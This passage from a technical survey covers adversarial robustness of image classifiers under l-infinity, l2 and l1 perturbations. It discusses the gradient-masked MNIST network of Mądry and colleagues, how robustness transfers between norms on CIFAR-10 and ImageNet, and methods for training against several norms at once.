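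At these ratios, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would correspond to an l2 budget of about 1.15, more than twice the usual 0.5. On ImageNet, 4/255 would correspond to about 3.3, close to the usual 3.0. Both conversions are only a rough guide because they extrapolate the ratios to budgets at which the undefended networks have no accuracy left.

Dong and colleagues used more evenly matched pairs of budgets when they measured how accuracy falls with more attack steps. On CIFAR-10, they paired an l-infinity budget of 8/255 with an l2 budget of 1.0, which is 57% of the full length. On ImageNet, where their networks took images of different sizes, they divided each l2 length by √d. Their l2 budget on that scale was √0.001, or about 0.032, which is 50% of their l-infinity budget of 16/255.

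### Where the linear account falls short

Networks with a stable ratio need not be linear. For a linear classifier with two classes, a single step along the sign of the gradient is the best l-infinity attack. On Schott and colleagues' MNIST network, that step needed a median perturbation of 0.10, while the best attacks needed 0.08. In l2, the single-step attack needed 1.4 and the best attacks 1.1. Some of the gap may come from having ten classes, since the gradient of the loss need not point towards the nearest wrong class.

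The gap is much wider for Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, where a single step needed a perturbation of 0.005 and repeated steps needed only 0.002. At 8/255, accuracy was 21.6% after a single step and zero after repeated steps. The gradient at the original image is therefore a poor guide even over these small distances. The ratio can still be stable if following the curved boundary shortens the perturbations by a similar factor in both norms.

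Individual images can have different ratios even when the overall ratio is stable, because two budgets that give equal accuracy leave the same number of images correctly classified, but not necessarily the same images.

The linear account also fits random noise poorly. It suggests that noise on MNIST must be about 28 times as long as the best l2 perturbation to fool the classifier. Schott and colleagues found a median length of 5.2 for Gaussian noise, which is only about five times as long. One likely reason is that noise can only brighten a black pixel, so on a mostly black image it adds a consistent grey haze instead of cancelling out.

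### Current classifiers and CLIP

The networks above date from 2020 or earlier, and their ratios may not hold for current architectures. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested their attack combinations on 13 models, all of them defended. Shirian and colleagues attacked undefended models that year, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but with l1 perturbations.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested four undefended image encoders from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on judging which images look alike. Their average accuracy was between 82% and 87% on unaltered images and at most 0.1% under either of two attacks. Accuracy this close to zero gives only an upper limit on the median distance for each attack, so these results can't be used to calculate the ratio between the two distances.

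*ReACT-CLIP* (2026), a defence paper, uses l-infinity perturbations for its main attack on undefended CLIP, with budgets of 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. If CLIP's accuracy falls as fast as that of the Restricted ImageNet network, which was down to 3.6% at 1/255, almost all of the drop happens below the smallest of these budgets. Measuring CLIP's ratio would then require l-infinity budgets below 1/255 and l2 budgets below about 1.

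## The MNIST model that resisted l-infinity but not l2

Undefended MNIST networks lose almost all their accuracy by the time l-infinity perturbations reach 0.11. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues published a network that kept 89.3% accuracy at 0.3. They also reported good accuracy under l2 perturbations as large as 4.5. Later attacks lowered the l-infinity figure by only about two percentage points but reduced accuracy to zero with l2 perturbations of 2.5.

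### The original measurements

The network is small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Mądry and colleagues trained it against PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 each. At a budget of 0.3, it kept 95.6% accuracy after one gradient step, 93.2% after 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% after 100 steps, and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. The same architecture with ordinary training fell to 6.4% after one step.

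They also used PGD to plot accuracy against perturbation size in both norms. Accuracy under l-infinity perturbations stayed high up to a size of 0.3 and dropped sharply just beyond it. Under l2 perturbations of size up to 5, the model still classified more than half the test images correctly.

There was some reason to doubt the l2 curve even then. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in l2. The image halfway between them is about 1.6 from each, and no classifier can give it both labels. This pair is extreme, but the median distance from a digit to the nearest one with a different label is less than 9, so many pairs have a midpoint within 4.5 of both digits. Mądry and colleagues themselves noted that changes this large could confuse people.

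### Attacks beyond the 0.3 limit

Mądry and colleagues released the network and invited others to attack it, with a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit. They made perturbations on three undefended networks and applied them to the defended one, so they did not need its gradients. Their attack, EAD, adds an l1 penalty to the sum that the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises:

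c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

EAD's l1 term favours large changes to a few pixels. At one setting, EAD fooled the defended network on 94.5% of 1,000 images. The successful perturbations had an average l2 length of 4.19, and their largest pixel change averaged 0.97. PGD fooled the network on 99.9% with an l-infinity budget of 0.8, but the average l2 length was 13.3.

Sharma and Chen concluded that l-infinity alone is a poor measure of visible change. Their perturbations exceeded the l-infinity limit of 0.3, so they do not contradict the l-infinity result. But their average successful perturbation had an l2 norm below 4.5, which is hard to reconcile with good accuracy at an l2 budget of 4.5.

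Schott and colleagues measured the l2 distances directly in 2018, using many attacks on the published network:

| l2 attack | Median distance | Accuracy at l2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | No success on half the images | 96% |
| DeepFool | 9.0 | 91% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.4 | 96% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 4.8 | 88% |
| Perturbations made on other networks | 3.7 | 94% |
| Pointwise Attack | 1.9 | 71% |
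| Boundary Attack | 1.4 | 37% |
| Best attack for each image | 1.4 | 35% |

The Boundary Attack uses only the label the network returns. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Without this attack, the network would have looked far more robust than it was. The other rows also suggest gradient masking. DeepFool, which follows gradients, needed larger perturbations than random noise did, and repeated gradient steps did worse by median distance than perturbations made on other networks.

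In l-infinity, the same study found a median distance of 0.34 and 88% accuracy at 0.3, which agrees well with the original result.

### How low the l2 curve goes

A gradient attack can also find these perturbations if it runs long enough. Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same network at an l2 budget of 3. They compared that network with one of their own, in which the l2 distance between two inputs never grows as they pass through the layers.

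| Maximum attack steps | Network of Mądry and colleagues | Network of Qian and Wegman |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 20.3% |
| 10,000 | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6% | 20.1% |

For one image of a 0, the attack found a perturbation of length 4.4 after 1,000 steps and one of length 2.1 after 10,000. Qian and Wegman suggested that adversarial training had made such perturbations harder to find but had not removed them. An evaluation that stopped at 1,000 steps would have ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

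Croce and Hein later confirmed this with their FAB attack and several others. They tested the same network alongside an undefended network and one with l2 adversarial training. In the table, "lowest" means the lowest accuracy any attack produced.

| l2 budget | Undefended, lowest | l-infinity training, PGD with one start | l-infinity training, lowest | l2 training, PGD with one start | l2 training, lowest |
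|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 92.2% | 65.4% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| 1.5 | 7.0% | 86.0% | 12.2% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.2% | 77.8% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 2.5 | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 37.6% |
| 3.0 | – | 59.8% | 0.0% | 17.4% | 10.2% |

The lowest accuracies show that l2 training gives better l2 robustness than l-infinity training at every budget from 1.5 up, but PGD with one start makes l-infinity training appear better. This error affected Qian and Wegman's work, which used the l-infinity-trained network as its l2 benchmark partly because a paper from Mądry's own laboratory had reported weaker l2 robustness from l2 training.

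Even FAB needed many starts. At a budget of 1.5, it reduced accuracy to 47.0% with one start, 20.6% with ten and 12.2% with 100. Croce and Hein attribute its success to using the gradient's direction but not its size. That cannot fully explain it, because their l2 version of PGD also discards the size by rescaling each gradient to a fixed length.

Including this network raises PGD's average l2 error in their comparison of attacks from 3.54 points to 9.51.

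### Thresholds in the first layer

Mądry and colleagues had already found a likely cause when they inspected the trained weights. The network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter subtracts a threshold from every pixel and replaces negative results with zero. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate formulas for the filters in a second copy of the network, where x is the brightness of a pixel:

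max(0, 0.60 (x − 0.3))

max(0, 1.34 (x − 0.3))

max(0, 0.86 (x − 0.7))

Most MNIST pixels are black. Raising a black pixel to 0.3 leaves all three outputs at zero, so an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.3 can brighten the whole background without affecting these filters. Raising the pixel to 0.6 changes the second output from 0 to 0.40. An l2 attacker can raise a few pixels this far and leave the rest unchanged.

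Linear interpolation between Croce and Hein's figures puts the network's median l2 distance at about 1.14. A change of that size can raise about eleven black pixels to 0.35, just past the first threshold, or two to 0.8. An l-infinity budget of 0.3 allows changes with an l2 length of up to 8.4, but these still fail on 87% of the images.

Thresholds also explain why gradient attacks failed only in l2. While a black pixel is below 0.3, small changes to it do not affect the filters, so the gradient barely indicates that a larger change would help. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose in steps. These steps do not hinder the Boundary Attack, which does not use the loss. PGD is reliable within an l-infinity budget of 0.3 because a black pixel cannot reach the threshold.

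Just beyond 0.3, every black pixel can cross the threshold at once, which probably causes the sharp drop in the l-infinity curve. The lowest accuracies Croce and Hein found were 87.2% at 0.3, 64.2% at 0.325 and 11.7% at 0.35.

The failure recurred when Tramèr and Boneh trained the same architecture again and tested it at an l2 budget of 2. The model's accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, and 11.3% when they counted the best attack on each image. An undefended network's accuracy was 8.5%.

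*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) provides a further check on the explanation. It found threshold filters in an MNIST network trained against l-infinity attacks but not in networks trained against l1 or l2 attacks. However, it found no consistent relation between the number of these filters and gradient masking, so later layers probably matter too.

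### What rounding does to each norm

Schott and colleagues also tested the effect of rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification, using an ordinary convolutional network and their own model, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"). ABS has a separate image generator for each digit and chooses the digit whose generator best reproduces the input.

| Model | Median l-infinity distance | Accuracy at l-infinity 0.3 | Median l2 distance | Accuracy at l2 1.5 |
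|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.08 | 0% | 1.1 | 8% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 0.34 | 64% | 0.9 | 3% |
| ABS | 0.23 | 8% | 2.3 | 80% |
| ABS with rounding | 0.44 | 77% | 1.3 | 39% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 0.34 | 88% | 1.4 | 35% |

Rounding raised the l-infinity distance and lowered the l2 distance in both cases. Rounding erases any change of less than 0.5 to a pure black or white pixel, however many pixels change, but an l2 perturbation of size 1.5 can flip nine such pixels. Grey pixels at the edges of strokes are easier to flip, which is probably why the rounded networks still failed at l-infinity distances below 0.5.

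Schott and colleagues concluded that adversarial training did not do much better than rounding. The median l-infinity adversarial perturbation supports this, since it is 0.34 for both, but at a perturbation size of 0.3 adversarial training is 24 points more accurate. Mądry and colleagues also found that simple thresholds were not enough. When they built the learned features into a network by hand and trained it normally, PGD fooled it on every test image.

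Under l-infinity perturbations, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues is more accurate than ABS with rounding only up to about the perturbation size used in its training. At 0.3, its accuracy is 88%, compared with 77% for ABS with rounding. At 0.35, its accuracy is 11.7%, while that of ABS with rounding must still be above 50%, because the median distance for ABS with rounding is 0.44.

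Training with a larger budget did not solve this. Sharma and Chen retrained the network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.3 it kept 91.1% accuracy under attack, but at 0.4 its accuracy was 11.35% both with and without an attack. That is exactly the share of 1s in the test set, so the network had almost certainly learned to label every image "1". The result for ABS with rounding suggests that the training failed, not that the images made robustness impossible at this budget.

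High accuracy at such large budgets is not always desirable. The 2019 paper *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* shows pairs of images that people label differently but that become identical after rounding, so a thresholding model confidently gives both images the label of the original.

The ABS figures may also be too high, because they come from attacks and the model's structure makes gradients hard to compute. Schott and colleagues designed a special attack for ABS and derived a lower limit of 0.69 on its average l2 distance. That limit, which assumes that a numerical search finds the true optimum, is well below the median of 2.3 from the attacks.

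Weak attacks can make a classifier look more robust than it is in l-infinity too. One example is nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the most similar training image. Against a one-step attack, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found it about as robust as the network of Mądry and colleagues up to 0.3, and more robust beyond that. The nearest-neighbour classifier of Schott and colleagues kept 68% accuracy at 0.3 against a one-step attack, but only 22% against all their attacks.

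### A failed measurement and a narrow defence

The l2 measurement failed because PGD could not find perturbations that existed. Better attacks corrected the curve without changing the network. The defence was also narrow, and no improvement in measurement could change that. Interpolated medians from the figures of Croce and Hein show how much each kind of training helped in each norm:

| Training | Median l-infinity distance | Median l2 distance | Ratio |
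|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.064 | 0.96 | 15 |
| l-infinity adversarial | 0.33 | 1.14 | 3.4 |
| l2 adversarial | 0.17 | 2.3 | 13 |

Training against l-infinity attacks multiplied the l-infinity distance by about five but increased the l2 distance by only about a fifth. Training against l2 attacks more than doubled both distances, but it did not protect the network at the usual l-infinity budget, because accuracy had already fallen to 0.8% at 0.25. An l2 budget about 15 times the l-infinity budget does equal damage to the undefended network, but using that ratio for the network of Mądry and colleagues would give an error of more than a factor of four.

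A network can be weak in another norm without its accuracy being measured badly, and the reverse can also happen. For the l2-trained network, PGD with 100 starts came within two percentage points of the lowest measured accuracy at every l2 budget, even though that network is weak in l-infinity. The CIFAR-10 defence whose accuracy fell from 90.2% to 0.3% was measured badly within a single norm.

Schott and colleagues described the defence as overfitted to l-infinity. Tramèr and Boneh call this somewhat unfair, because the network does what it was trained to do. They also prove that certain data make some trade-offs between norms unavoidable. In their example, each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. A small l-infinity change can reverse all the weak features, and an l1 change of size 2 can reverse the strong one. On such data, any classifier's accuracies under the two attacks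 add up to at most 100%, so their average is at most 50%, no better than guessing between two classes.

MNIST shows a similar conflict between l-infinity and l1. The smallest perturbations that Croce and Hein found had an average l1 size of 6.04 for the undefended network and 3.36 for the l-infinity-trained one, which was therefore easier to fool in l1. The theorem does not cover l2 paired with l-infinity, so it doesn't show that the l2 weakness was inevitable.

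Goodfellow's objection that an l2 budget can allow one digit to be turned into another is fair for budgets of 3 or 4.5. It does not account for the model's failures at a median perturbation length of 1.14, because the digit usually remains clear at that size. Schott and colleagues found the perturbations visible but saw little in them that resembled another digit.

Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on the worst of l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks for each image, but it still learned thresholds. Its l2 accuracy at a budget of 2 was 75.7% under PGD but 56.0% under all attacks. It classified only 52.4% of images correctly under attacks in all three norms. A network trained against l2 attacks alone had 71.8% accuracy in l2 and showed no sign of the same masking.

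### Why MNIST may exaggerate the difference

Thresholding works on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) call l-infinity robustness on MNIST "a particularly easy case". They found that adding a thresholding layer, with no other change to the network or its training, gave nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1.

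On artificial data in which every value is either −1 or +1, one training example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier, but a linear classifier that resists l-infinity attacks needs more examples as the number of input values grows. Adding a threshold at zero removes the need for extra examples, because any change smaller than 1 leaves every sign the same. When the values instead follow a bell curve around each class average, every learning method needs the extra examples to resist these attacks.

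Colour photographs have many intermediate pixel values, so a threshold that protects some pixels leaves others close to it. A network trained on them is less able to gain l-infinity robustness in a way that doesn't help against l2. The CIFAR-10 network that Araujo and colleagues trained against l-infinity attacks kept 43% accuracy in l-infinity and 37% in l2 at budgets of equal volume. The MNIST network kept 87% in l-infinity at 0.3 and 0% at the equal-volume l2 budget of 4.1. That l2 budget is large enough to change some true labels, which explains part of the contrast, but even at 2.0 the network kept only 0.2%.

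## Models trained in one norm and tested in another

Robustness transfers between l-infinity and l2 better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On ImageNet, how well it transfers depends heavily on the network. Scionis and colleagues made the broadest measurements, attacking each of their 30 defended models in several norms, including norms not used in its training.

### CIFAR-10

The table gives robust accuracy under the 12,000-query combination of attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1. Each model is named after the first author of the work that produced it.

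| Model | Training norm | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | l-infinity | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% |
| Gowal | l-infinity | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Rade | l-infinity | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| Rade | l2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| Engstrom | l-infinity | 51.5% | 58.6% | 4.7% |
| Engstrom | l2 | 30.1% | 70.4% | 27.1% |
| Jiang | l1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| Maini | all three | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

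The two customary budgets lower the Wang model's accuracy by similar amounts, which is typical of l-infinity training. Twelve of the CIFAR-10 models were trained only in l-infinity. One of them had zero accuracy in all of these norms. For the other eleven, l2 accuracy averaged 4 points higher than l-infinity accuracy, ranging from 4 points lower to 8 points higher.

An l2 budget of 0.5 is close to the equal-accuracy budget for these models, although it is only 29% of the l2 length of a perturbation that changes every input value by the full l-infinity budget. The equal-accuracy l2 budget is therefore about 16 times the l-infinity budget, compared with about 37 times for the undefended CIFAR-10 network. The linear account predicts a decrease because l-infinity training tends to concentrate a network's sensitivity on fewer input values.

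The four models trained on l2 perturbations had l2 accuracy 33 to 40 points higher than their l-infinity accuracy, so the l2 budget at which the two accuracies would be equal must be well above 0.5.

The Rade and Engstrom pairs allow a fairer comparison because both models in each pair share an architecture, ResNet-18 for Rade and ResNet-50 for Engstrom. In both pairs, the l2-trained model was about 12 points more accurate than the l-infinity-trained model under l2 perturbations. Under l-infinity perturbations, it was 13 points less accurate in the Rade pair and 21 points less accurate in the Engstrom pair. It was also far more accurate under l1 perturbations, where l-infinity training leaves almost no accuracy.

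Models trained against l2 attacks probably lose accuracy under l-infinity attacks as much because the training budget was small as because the norm changed. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 does about as much damage as an l2 budget of 1.15, so training at an l2 budget of 0.5 prepares a model for a much weaker attack. The clean accuracy results in *VanillaBench* fit this explanation, since of its four combinations of dataset and norm, robust models lose the least clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 0.5.

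Brief further training can shift robustness from one norm to the other. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2022) trained two large CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture for three more epochs (passes through the training images), each against attacks in the other norm.

| Network | l-infinity accuracy | l2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity training | 65.6% | 66.9% |
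| The same, then three epochs in l2 | 47.4% | 80.0% |
| l2 training | 43.1% | 81.7% |
| The same, then three epochs in l-infinity | 58.5% | 73.5% |

Three epochs are too few to learn robust features from scratch, so much of what these networks learn must be useful in both norms. The last few epochs largely determine the balance of robustness between the two.

### ImageNet

All ten ImageNet models in the pool were trained against l-infinity perturbations, and all lost more accuracy at an l2 budget of 3.0 than at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The l2 budget is about half the l2 norm of the largest perturbation the l-infinity budget allows.

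| Model | l-infinity 4/255 | l2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Salman (the weaker of two) | 29.7% | 1.0% |
| Chen | 45.3% | 4.8% |
| Debenedetti | 46.1% | 25.6% |
| Rodriguez-Munoz | 54.1% | 15.5% |
| Singh (the best of three in l2) | 51.3% | 31.3% |

Five of the ten models kept less than 5% accuracy under l2 perturbations, and the other five kept between 15% and 31%. Accuracy under l-infinity perturbations does not explain this split, because the Chen and Debenedetti models are almost equal in l-infinity but 21 points apart in l2.

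The pool has no l2-trained ImageNet model, so its figures cannot separate the effect of a large l2 budget from the effect of l-infinity training. Croce and Hein compare l-infinity-trained and l2-trained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, both from the same library, at a smaller l2 budget of 2.0. The l-infinity-trained network had 29.8% accuracy in l-infinity and 17.7% in l2. The l2-trained network, trained with a budget of 3.0, had 25.0% and 40.5%. Its accuracy was therefore about 5 points lower in l-infinity but about 23 points higher in l2, a much better trade-off than for the CIFAR-10 networks. A plausible reason is that the two kinds of training use attacks of similar strength. For undefended ImageNet networks, an l2 budget of about 3.3, close to the 3.0 used in training, matches an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

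How well robustness carries over to another norm also depends on the model's architecture. Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. The same research group had trained both models against l-infinity perturbations. The ResNet's l-infinity accuracy was 36.7% and the transformer's was 35.6%, but at an l2 budget of 2.0 the ResNet's accuracy was 15.6% and the transformer's was 40.1%.

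Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that a network's first layers can have a large effect on its l2 accuracy, so whether it is a transformer or a convolutional network is not the only factor. They compared two ways of building these layers. A patch stem cuts the image into squares and processes each one separately, while a convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually with small overlapping filters. All the networks below had l-infinity training at 4/255 with the same full training recipe, and the l2 budget is again 2.0.

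| Network | Stem | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | Patch | 48.6% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 49.5% | 48.4% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S (transformer) | Patch | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 48.1% | 50.4% |

The convolutional stem raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points under l-infinity perturbations and by 10 to 13 points under l2 perturbations. With that stem, the convolutional networks and the transformer were nearly equal in accuracy under l2 perturbations.

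The starting point for adversarial training also mattered, though less consistently. Starting from a normally trained network instead of random weights raised l2 accuracy from 28.9% to 42.4% for the ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem, but lowered it by a point for the ViT-S with a patch stem. Heavy augmentation (strongly distorting and mixing the training images) lowered the ConvNeXt-T's l2 accuracy by 4 points with a patch stem and raised it by 5 points with a convolutional stem. The reason these components help more in l2 than in l-infinity is not known from these experiments, but comparing the designs only in l-infinity would miss most of the difference between them.

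### Larger training budgets

All these models were trained at one or two standard budgets. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, varied both the training budget and the type of attack. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with l-infinity budgets that doubled from 1/255 to 32/255 and l2 budgets that doubled from 0.59 to 18.8. They also used l1 attacks, elastic deformation (which shifts pixels smoothly to nearby positions) and a JPEG attack (which limits how much the values stored by JPEG compression can change). They tested every network against 32 combinations of attack type and budget.

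Robustness to elastic deformation transferred worst. At large training budgets, training against elastic deformation raised accuracy against large deformations but lowered it against all other types of perturbation. More adversarial training can therefore make a model weaker outside its threat model, and a test at one small budget would not reveal this.

Kang and colleagues compared l2 with l-infinity training, pairing l-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 with l2 budgets from 1.18 to 18.8. In each pair, l2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against l-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against everything else. Each l2 budget was 300 times the l-infinity budget, or 77% of the largest l2 length that the l-infinity budget allows. This ratio is higher than the ratio of about 212 for the undefended Restricted ImageNet network, so the l2-trained networks may have faced harder attacks in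 training.

But a second comparison does not depend on the pairing. Against the stronger half of the attacks, the network trained with an l2 budget of 18.8 did about as well as or better than the l-infinity-trained networks, even when Kang and colleagues picked the best l-infinity training budget for each attack. They read this as some evidence that l2 is the better norm to train against. Their accuracies are not comparable with those of Scionis and colleagues because they used attacks that target one randomly chosen wrong class per image, which is harder than causing any error.

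### A conflict that no classifier can avoid

Training in one norm might leave weaknesses in another simply because training never covers them. A deeper possibility is that the data force a choice. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this can happen, using the artificial data with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 values:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
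- x₁ to x_d are each yη plus independent normal noise of variance 1, where η = α/√d.

A classifier can use the sign of x₀, which no l-infinity change smaller than 1 can reverse, or it can add up the weak values, whose noise largely cancels out. With α = 5 and d = 3,072, the sum gives the right label on almost every unaltered input. Bringing a typical sum to zero takes an l1 change of about 277, but an l-infinity change of only 0.09.

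The theorem concerns budgets of 2η in l-infinity and 2 in l1. A short argument shows why no classifier can resist both:

1. Take the inputs with label +1 and lower every weak value by 2η, as the l-infinity budget allows. The weak values now have mean −η, exactly like those of inputs with label −1.
2. Take the inputs with label −1 and reverse the sign of x₀, an l1 change of 2. Now x₀ is +1 with probability p₀, exactly as for inputs with label +1.
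3. The two altered groups have the same distribution but opposite correct labels. If a classifier labels a share s of the first group correctly, it labels the same share of the second group wrongly.

The same reasoning holds with the labels swapped, so accuracies under the l-infinity and l1 attacks add up to at most 100%.

Tramèr and Boneh state the theorem for l1, but it also holds for an l2 budget of 2, because changing one value by 2 has length 2 in both norms. With α = 5, a classifier that adds up the weak values keeps 99.9% accuracy at that l2 budget, and one that uses x₀ keeps accuracy p₀ at the l-infinity budget, but no classifier can average better than guessing across the two attacks. As d grows, the weak values become harder to attack relative to x₀ in l1, while in l2 the distance needed to reverse their sum stays near α.

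Real images may not have this structure. A practical test for a trade-off compares one network trained for all the norms with separate networks that each specialise in one. If there is no trade-off and the specialists fail on the same images, the joint network could be as accurate against all the attacks as the weakest specialist is against attacks in its own norm.

On MNIST, networks trained on a single norm and attacked in that norm were 91.1% accurate for l-infinity, 71.8% for l2 and 78.5% for l1 (at a budget of 10). The joint network's accuracy was 52.4%, almost 20 points below the lowest of these. Gradient masking accounts for part of that gap. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used only l-infinity at 4/255 and l1 at 7.8. The single-norm networks were 71.0% and 66.2% accurate, and the best joint network 61.1%, 5 points below the lower of the two. The joint CIFAR-10 networks reached 100%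 accuracy on their training images, which suggests that they memorised examples for which they had not learned features that resist both attacks.

### Training against several norms

Developers have proposed several ways to include more than one norm in adversarial training:

- MAX, from Tramèr and Boneh, runs a separate attack in each norm and trains on whichever result has the highest loss.
- AVG, also theirs, trains on all the results together.
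- MSD (multi steepest descent), from Maini, Wong and Kolter, runs a single attack. At every step it tries an l1, an l2 and an l-infinity move and keeps the most damaging one.
- SAT (stochastic adversarial training) picks one norm at random for each batch of images.
- E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training), from Croce and Hein, uses only l1 and l-infinity, one per batch.

Croce and Hein trained the same ResNet-18 architecture on CIFAR-10 with each method and with each norm alone. The last column counts an image only if the model still classifies it correctly under the attacks in all three norms, at the usual perturbation sizes.

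| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| l2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| l1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
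| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Every joint method roughly doubled the best single-norm result in the last column. The highest joint result, 44.0%, is only about 4 points below the weakest specialist's 48.1%. For all five joint methods, accuracy against all three norms is within 2 points of accuracy against l-infinity alone. Nearly every image classified correctly under the l-infinity attack is also classified correctly under the other two, so at these budgets the l-infinity attack largely determines accuracy against all three.

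The Maini model in the pool of Scionis and colleagues fits the general pattern in that its accuracy does not collapse completely in any norm, while that of the l-infinity-trained models does in l1. However, the l1-trained Jiang model is more accurate in l1 and l2 and practically equal in l-infinity. The Maini model is an early one, and its results reflect the progress of training methods since 2019 more than the quality of MSD, which did well when Croce and Hein trained models with it and the other methods.

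The methods differ more in training time than in accuracy. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning runs, one epoch took 160 seconds with E-AT, 306 with MSD and 466 with MAX, compared with 151 for ordinary l-infinity adversarial training.

### l2 robustness without l2 attacks

E-AT does not train on l2 perturbations because the convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity balls at their usual budgets contains an l2 ball of radius about 0.61, larger than the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

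The ResNet-18 results are consistent with this. E-AT reached 66.4% accuracy against l2 attacks, close to the 68.7% of the network trained on them. But training on l1 attacks alone gave 64.9%, so adding l-infinity attacks contributed little to the l2 result. The experiment with varying pairs of l1 and l-infinity budgets, in which the l2 curve followed the hull formula, is stronger evidence.

Croce and Hein also examined MAX and MSD, two methods that do compute l2 attacks during training. The l2 attack almost never had the highest loss, so these methods hardly used it. The l-infinity attack had the highest loss most often, and the l1 attack did so three to four times less often.

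Tramèr and Boneh test the same idea in another way, by letting an attacker mix two perturbations, using a fraction β of the l-infinity budget and 1 − β of the l1 budget. These mixtures fill exactly the convex hull of the two regions. For a linear classifier, mixing gives the attacker no advantage. Mixing lowered the accuracy of their joint CIFAR-10 network from 61.1% to 58.0%, so the network behaved almost as the flat-boundary argument predicts.

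*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to larger networks. It covers three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, trained on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets. After the last epoch of training with stochastic gradient descent, the networks trained on l1 and l-infinity perturbations were within 3 percentage points of the l2-trained ones in l2 accuracy, and on two of the five architectures they were slightly better.

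The approach also works on ImageNet. Croce and Hein trained the l-infinity-trained ResNet-50 with E-AT for one more epoch. Its l2 accuracy at a budget of 2.0 rose from 17.7% to 41.1%, about equal to the l2-trained network's 40.5%, while its l-infinity accuracy fell only from 29.8% to 27.3%. Its accuracy against all three norms rose from 0% to 21.7%.

Whether l2 attacks are redundant depends on the budgets. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on weight statistics to adversarial training, reports the best accuracy against all three norms at two sets of CIFAR-10 budgets. The first set is 2/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1, and the second is 8/255, 1.5 and 12. The hull formula gives l2 radii of about 0.31 and 0.61, both smaller than the l2 budgets. In both cases, even a linear classifier that is robust in l1 and l-infinity may not be robust at the l2 budget.

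### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved joint robustness modestly. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mix of expert networks. Its accuracy against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, its accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD.

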